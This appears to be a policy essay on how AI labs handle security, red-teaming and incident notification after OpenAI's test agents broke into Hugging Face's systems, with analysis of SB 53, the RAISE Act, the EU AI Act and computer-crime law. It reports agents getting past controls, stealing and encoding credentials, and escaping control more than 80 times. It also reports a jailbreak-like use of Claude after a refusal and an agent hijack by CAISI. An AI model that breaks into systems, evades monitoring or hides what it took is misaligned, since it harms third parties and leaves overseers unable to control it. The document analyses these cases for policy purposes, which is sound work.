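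Hacktron is only one firm, and OpenAI decides what to show it. Its contract with OpenAI can't by itself authorise attacks on suppliers' machines. An open bounty brings in people who think differently from Hacktron's staff, so OpenAI probably needs both the contract and a bounty.

OpenAI also hired Cathedral, days after the news of the firm's break-in at Anthropic. Cathedral had seen Slack messages about a competitor's models, and nothing suggests that it passed anything on. But few firms have this skill, and labs that hire them will have to trust them to keep each client's secrets from the others.

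### Testing with a competitor's model

Both partnerships rely on OpenAI's own models, although Hacktron had used Claude to break into the forum. Hacktron gets broader access to these models through Daybreak Red, and OpenAI says Cathedral's researchers will use them too.

Labs also have good reason to use competitors' models, because different models miss different flaws. On ExploitGym, the best model failed to exploit about a third of the flaws that at least one model exploited. Brockman tells other organisations that OpenAI's competitors are worth evaluating, and that advice should apply to OpenAI too.

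A lab's own model is a better choice for some tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to escape its research systems or reach the internet. The systems have to contain those models, so a competitor's model would be less relevant for this test.

When a lab uses a competitor's model for security work, the competitor can see that work. Security tools are most useful when they can read source code. OpenAI's new Red Team product examines a customer's code and possible attack paths, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). Its companion product for repairs connects to the customer's GitHub repository and can run its scans on OpenAI's cloud. If Anthropic used these products on its most important code, it would give OpenAI that code and a list of its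 weaknesses. Promises not to keep the data would help, but providers often require customers with vetted access to let them keep it.

A lab can reveal much less by giving the competitor's model only outside access, with no source code or internal documents. The competitor would then learn little that it couldn't get from the same public websites, except for any flaws the model found, so the lab should be ready to fix those immediately. The lab could also have the model test a copy of the system with the names removed, or it could run an open-weight model on its own machines. Running an open-weight model reveals nothing to the competitor, but the lab would have to use a weaker model.

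A government institute might be a better go-between. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI first thought nobody could exploit. CAISI's team then combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could impersonate the user on other websites. An institute like this could use several labs' models to test one lab's systems without being a competitor. It would still have to send its requests to the models' makers, unless they let it run the models itself.

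Microsoft, which develops its own AI models, has already accepted help from another developer. *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models* (The Decoder) reports that Microsoft gets OpenAI's models for security work and in return helps protect OpenAI's models and infrastructure. But Microsoft and OpenAI are long-standing partners, so their arrangement is weak evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic would agree to a similar one.

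### What security costs research

In August, OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express that cites an unnamed source for the figure. India TV News' *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* calls them product engineers. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* says OpenAI asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time, which would be a much smaller commitment than a transfer.

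OpenAI says more than 250 people worked on its security drive, which covered over 100 parts of its services. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, which suggests the company had many known problems that it could fix quickly once it gave people the time.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, doubts that labs will keep this up. He wrote that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI's experience partly supports his view. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it temporarily slowed its work to meet its security standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run of one type. By November, the company was saying that its new requirements slowed model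 releases.

However, most of that delay came from containing OpenAI's own models, not from keeping outsiders away. Narrowing the permissions of the forum's tokens was quick and probably didn't hinder researchers. Restricting who can read the main repository would hinder them much more, because they and their coding agents use it.

Whether a security measure that slows research is worthwhile depends on how much theft it prevents. Suppose a measure slows a lab's research by 2%, or about a week a year, and a serious theft would erase three months of the lab's lead. If the measure lowers the yearly chance of such a theft by ten percentage points, it saves about nine days a year on average, slightly more than the week lost. A reduction of five points would save only four to five days, which wouldn't make up for the delay. Nobody knows the real numbers, and this calculation also omits the harm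 to customers whose accounts an intruder could open.

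## Notice, liability and cooperation between labs

A lab may need someone else to tell it about an intrusion, however much it spends on security. Hacktron told OpenAI about the July break-in, and OpenAI told Hugging Face whose agents had attacked it. Hacktron and OpenAI probably had no legal duty to share this information.

### What the frontier AI laws cover

California's law on frontier models, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires companies that train very large models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

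Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The first two are death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights, or after a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth, which requires no harm, is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

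LawAI, which studies AI law, considers it "far from clear" whether the attack on Hugging Face met this definition. Only the fourth kind could plausibly have applied. OpenAI's agents got past the company's controls in a test meant to measure hacking rather than deception, but it's debatable whether they deceived OpenAI, and nobody has settled how much extra risk is "material". The state decided that the law didn't apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incidents Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer didn't trigger the law either.

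The definition also leaves out much of the harm a cross-lab attack could do. A lab whose weights were stolen wouldn't have to report the theft if nobody was hurt, though the same law's whistleblower protections use a broader definition that includes damage to property. Most attacks directed by outsiders also don't have to be reported, because a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic might have nothing to report, for example, if someone used Claude to cause $2 billion of damage and supervised it throughout.

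The law also doesn't require anyone to tell the attacked company. Reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state may share them only with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Members of the public can also submit reports through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Hugging Face could have used the portal in mid-July, but it didn't yet know whose model had attacked it.

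New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cuts the reporting deadline to 72 hours (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and sends reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. LawAI notes that New York, California and Illinois, which has a similar law, define a critical safety incident identically. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore raise the same doubts in all three states.

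A shorter notice deadline wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI told it on the same day that OpenAI recognised the activity as its own agents' work. Most of the delay came earlier, while the evidence sat unread in OpenAI's records. A deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident doesn't shorten that period, and may give the developer a small reason not to look hard for incidents.

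OpenAI itself proposed a partial remedy in August, though it had opposed a stricter California bill in 2024. It asked the state to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would address the unread records, but the proposal Engadget quotes doesn't mention telling the other organisation.

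### European rules and breach notification

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under a voluntary code of practice, signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of its weights.

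The European rules are broader than California's because a break-in can count even if nobody is hurt. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that ran most of the agents at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and was already on sale, so the exemption might not cover the whole attack.

Ordinary breach notification laws put the duty to notify on the company that lost the data. In California, a business must tell residents within 30 days if an intruder has taken certain kinds of personal information about them. A business that stores such data for another company must tell that company immediately. Under the EU's data protection regulation, GDPR, the company responsible for the data has 72 hours to tell a regulator, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

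Lawmakers wrote breach-notification laws for cases where the attacker hides. These laws might have required Hugging Face to notify its users, but they did not require OpenAI to notify Hugging Face. They also protect personal information rather than trade secrets, so someone could steal a lab's training methods without triggering them.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does the attacked company have to be told? |
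|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | State emergency office, or another authority if life is at risk | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Department of Financial Services | No |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
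| California breach law | Theft of certain personal information | 30 days | Affected residents; the attorney general if there are more than 500 | It makes the report |
| GDPR | Breach of personal data | 72 hours for the regulator | Regulator; affected people if the risk is high | It makes the report |

### California's suit over the test agents

Computer-crime law is poorly suited to attacks that no person directed. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the agents to access Hugging Face's systems. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on other laws when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November.

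The California Attorney General brought the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition claim alleges in part that OpenAI misled the public when it gave assurances that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight. The nuisance claim is that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

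Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models could hack and removed their safeguards in an environment with known weaknesses. The warnings that OpenAI missed in June and early July support his argument. The complaint is less convincing in claiming that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it, because OpenAI found the stolen credentials itself and wrote to Hugging Face first.

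According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The attorney general's office went further than the complaint when it called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). A developer can lose control of an agent without the agent breaking into anyone's systems, and outsiders can't tell how many of the incidents affected another company without a description of each one.

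The state says it asked for those descriptions and didn't get them. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. The complaint describes OpenAI's response as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major lab has identified. He also said the company had published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Other labs' incidents are a good reason to investigate those labs, but they don't show that OpenAI was careful enough. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

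Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those practices. The unfair competition law also allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation, which would total about $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents once. The fines could be far larger if the court instead counted each customer who was misled, because OpenAI has so many customers. Any fines would go to public funds rather than to Hugging Face.

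Hugging Face would need its own claim to get money for itself, and it doesn't seem to have brought one. It could argue that OpenAI was negligent, but California courts often refuse to compensate financial losses in negligence cases when nobody was hurt and nothing was physically damaged. The costs of the investigation and of replacing a thousand passwords might well be such a loss.

Campaign groups filed a broader suit a few days before the state did. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. It lists incidents well outside the AI industry, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that they lost money or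 property, so the groups may struggle to have their claims heard on the merits. Their complaint also cites a filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, a victim who won a very large claim might be unable to collect it.

### Inquiries by other states and in Washington

Fifteen states, led by Iowa, demanded information from OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later, one of those states, Alabama, announced a subpoena about the company's oversight and safeguards (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In September, Bonta said his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI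 Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI before it knew who the attacker was. METR has also testified to Congress, according to CyberScoop, that many labs rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. This testimony matters for liability because a court deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care will probably consider what other labs were doing.

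### When a break-in counts as authorised

For an outsider-directed attack, computer-crime law fits much better, because a person chose the target. What matters most is whether that person had permission.

The US Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2021, in the case of a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate. The court held that he hadn't broken this law because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a bad purpose. On that reading, the law covers access to computer systems or data that are off limits to the user. The ruling doesn't help someone who uses a stolen token, because the token's owner hasn't agreed to let anyone else use it, even if the service accepts it.

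A bug bounty can supply the missing permission. Companies typically promise to treat research within the programme's rules as authorised and not to sue over it. The promise covers only the company's own systems and legal claims, so OpenAI can't give permission on behalf of a prosecutor, Discourse, or a customer whose messages a researcher reads. Because OpenAI had excluded tests of the forum, its promise probably didn't protect Hacktron's researchers there.

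OpenAI later paid the researchers and hired their firm, so it evidently doesn't plan to sue. But that may not change their legal position at the time of the access. Uber paid two hackers $100,000 through its bounty programme and had them sign an agreement describing their actions as research. In 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Uber's former security chief for covering up the breach, rejecting his argument that the agreement had authorised the break-in after the fact.

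Researchers who act in good faith have some protection even without permission. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people who enter a computer solely to test or fix its security and who take care to avoid harm. Hacktron's researchers would have a good case under that policy, since they reported everything quickly and say they read no code. A prosecutor could object that entering an employee's account after the first report went beyond what the test needed. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. Hacktron is an Indian firm, so Indian law may matter too. Unauthorised access is a crime there if the person acted dishonestly or fraudulently, which would be hard to prove in this case.

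### Whether Anthropic could be liable

US criminal law generally punishes helping someone commit a crime only if the helper intended to help. Anthropic forbids unauthorised attacks and its model at first refused, so it would be hard to show that Anthropic intended to help anyone hack OpenAI.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would probably not help a victim sue the model's developer for damages. It lets victims sue attackers but expressly rules out claims for negligent design of software. The victim would have to use ordinary negligence or product liability law and argue that the developer should have foreseen and prevented the attack. Courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a customer's crime, particularly when the customer could have used a different product, as Hacktron's team probably could have.

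A claim against a model's maker would be much stronger if the maker had known about the attack. If Anthropic's staff had read a conversation in which a customer described breaking into OpenAI, and had left the account open, a court might see that as a failure to act on a specific warning. This gives providers an incentive to monitor less, because closer monitoring makes them more likely to learn of attacks. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by protecting providers that promptly report what they find.

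### What labs already share

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in AI models. The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had at least a formal agreement to share such information more than a year before the July attacks. Hugging Face was not a member.

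OpenAI and Hugging Face had to improvise their cooperation. The day after both companies recognised the same stolen credentials, OpenAI said it was working with Hugging Face on a fuller account, according to KQED. Each company eventually published its own. The cooperation helped, but OpenAI still controlled which agent records Hugging Face could see.

### What a useful channel would carry

The companies could have matched those credentials sooner without revealing them. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from it to a long random password. When Hugging Face found the intrusion on 13 July, it could have sent hashes of the stolen credentials to every large lab. Each lab would then have hashed the credentials in its agents' files and looked for a match. OpenAI might have recognised its agents a week earlier.

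It might also have missed them, because the agents had encoded many of the secrets they stole. A good channel would therefore also carry the times of the attack, the network addresses and the names of any unfamiliar servers. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of OpenAI's package server, and one question to the right person at OpenAI could have been enough.

If an outsider directed the attack, the victim would send the model's maker different evidence, such as the malicious picture and the time it arrived. The maker could search its retained conversations for the code that produced the picture, then close the customer's account. It would need to tell the victim which systems the customer had discussed, and perhaps who the customer was.

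Customer privacy limits that last step. The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what some online services may disclose about their customers' messages, though it gives them much more freedom to share account details with another private company. It isn't settled how far the law covers conversations with an AI model. A cautious lab would probably close the account itself, tell the victim what to look for, and leave it to the police to identify the customer.

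Competition law is less of an obstacle to sharing cyber threat information than labs sometimes suggest. Rivals who exchange prices or release plans can face serious legal trouble, but US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. In 2015, Congress passed a law protecting such sharing from competition claims if companies first remove irrelevant personal information. That law lapsed in September 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily.

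Trade secrets are harder to deal with. The best evidence about the July agents was their recorded reasoning, which also reveals how OpenAI trains and tests its models. OpenAI let investigators from METR and Redwood read it under restrictions, but is unlikely to give Anthropic the same access. An outside body could read the records for both sides, though it would need to work faster than an inquiry that began weeks after the attack.

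Labs also have reason to fear embarrassment. A competitor that learns of a breach could tell customers or reporters, or could find out about a weakness before it is fixed. A lab's publications can also be used in court. According to NPR, California drew on OpenAI's own disclosures for its complaint.

### Mandatory or voluntary rules

July's attack strengthens the case for voluntary rules. The public learned about it because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to publish. A law written for this kind of danger didn't apply, because the first big incident didn't fit the definitions legislators had written in 2025.

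A broad legal duty to report could also overwhelm whoever received the reports. In AISI's tests, models did something out of scope or forbidden in about one in ten runs. OpenAI runs tests with about 20,000 agents. At AISI's rate, one such test could produce 2,000 reports, most of them trivial, if the lab had to report every such action.

But voluntary disclosure depends on the developer's willingness, and the 80 incidents suggest that OpenAI was only partly willing. A lab that discloses more than its rivals also takes more of the blame, which was roughly Pusateri's complaint. A shared legal duty to disclose would spread that burden. LawAI adds that incident reports help governments prepare and can settle disagreements about how dangerous the technology is. NPR describes the agreement that major AI companies signed at the White House after the summer's incidents as nonbinding, so it doesn't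 create a legal duty.

A narrow duty to notify would probably get most of the benefit. A developer that finds good evidence that its model entered another organisation's systems without permission could be required to tell that organisation within a day and a regulator within a few days after that. The entry would trigger the duty, so nobody would have to prove injury or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI would have had to notify Hugging Face, which it did anyway, as well as Modal's customer and the owner of the other account its agents used. The duty would work less well for attacks like Hacktron's, because a developer often can't tell whether the systems a customer is testing belong to someone else.
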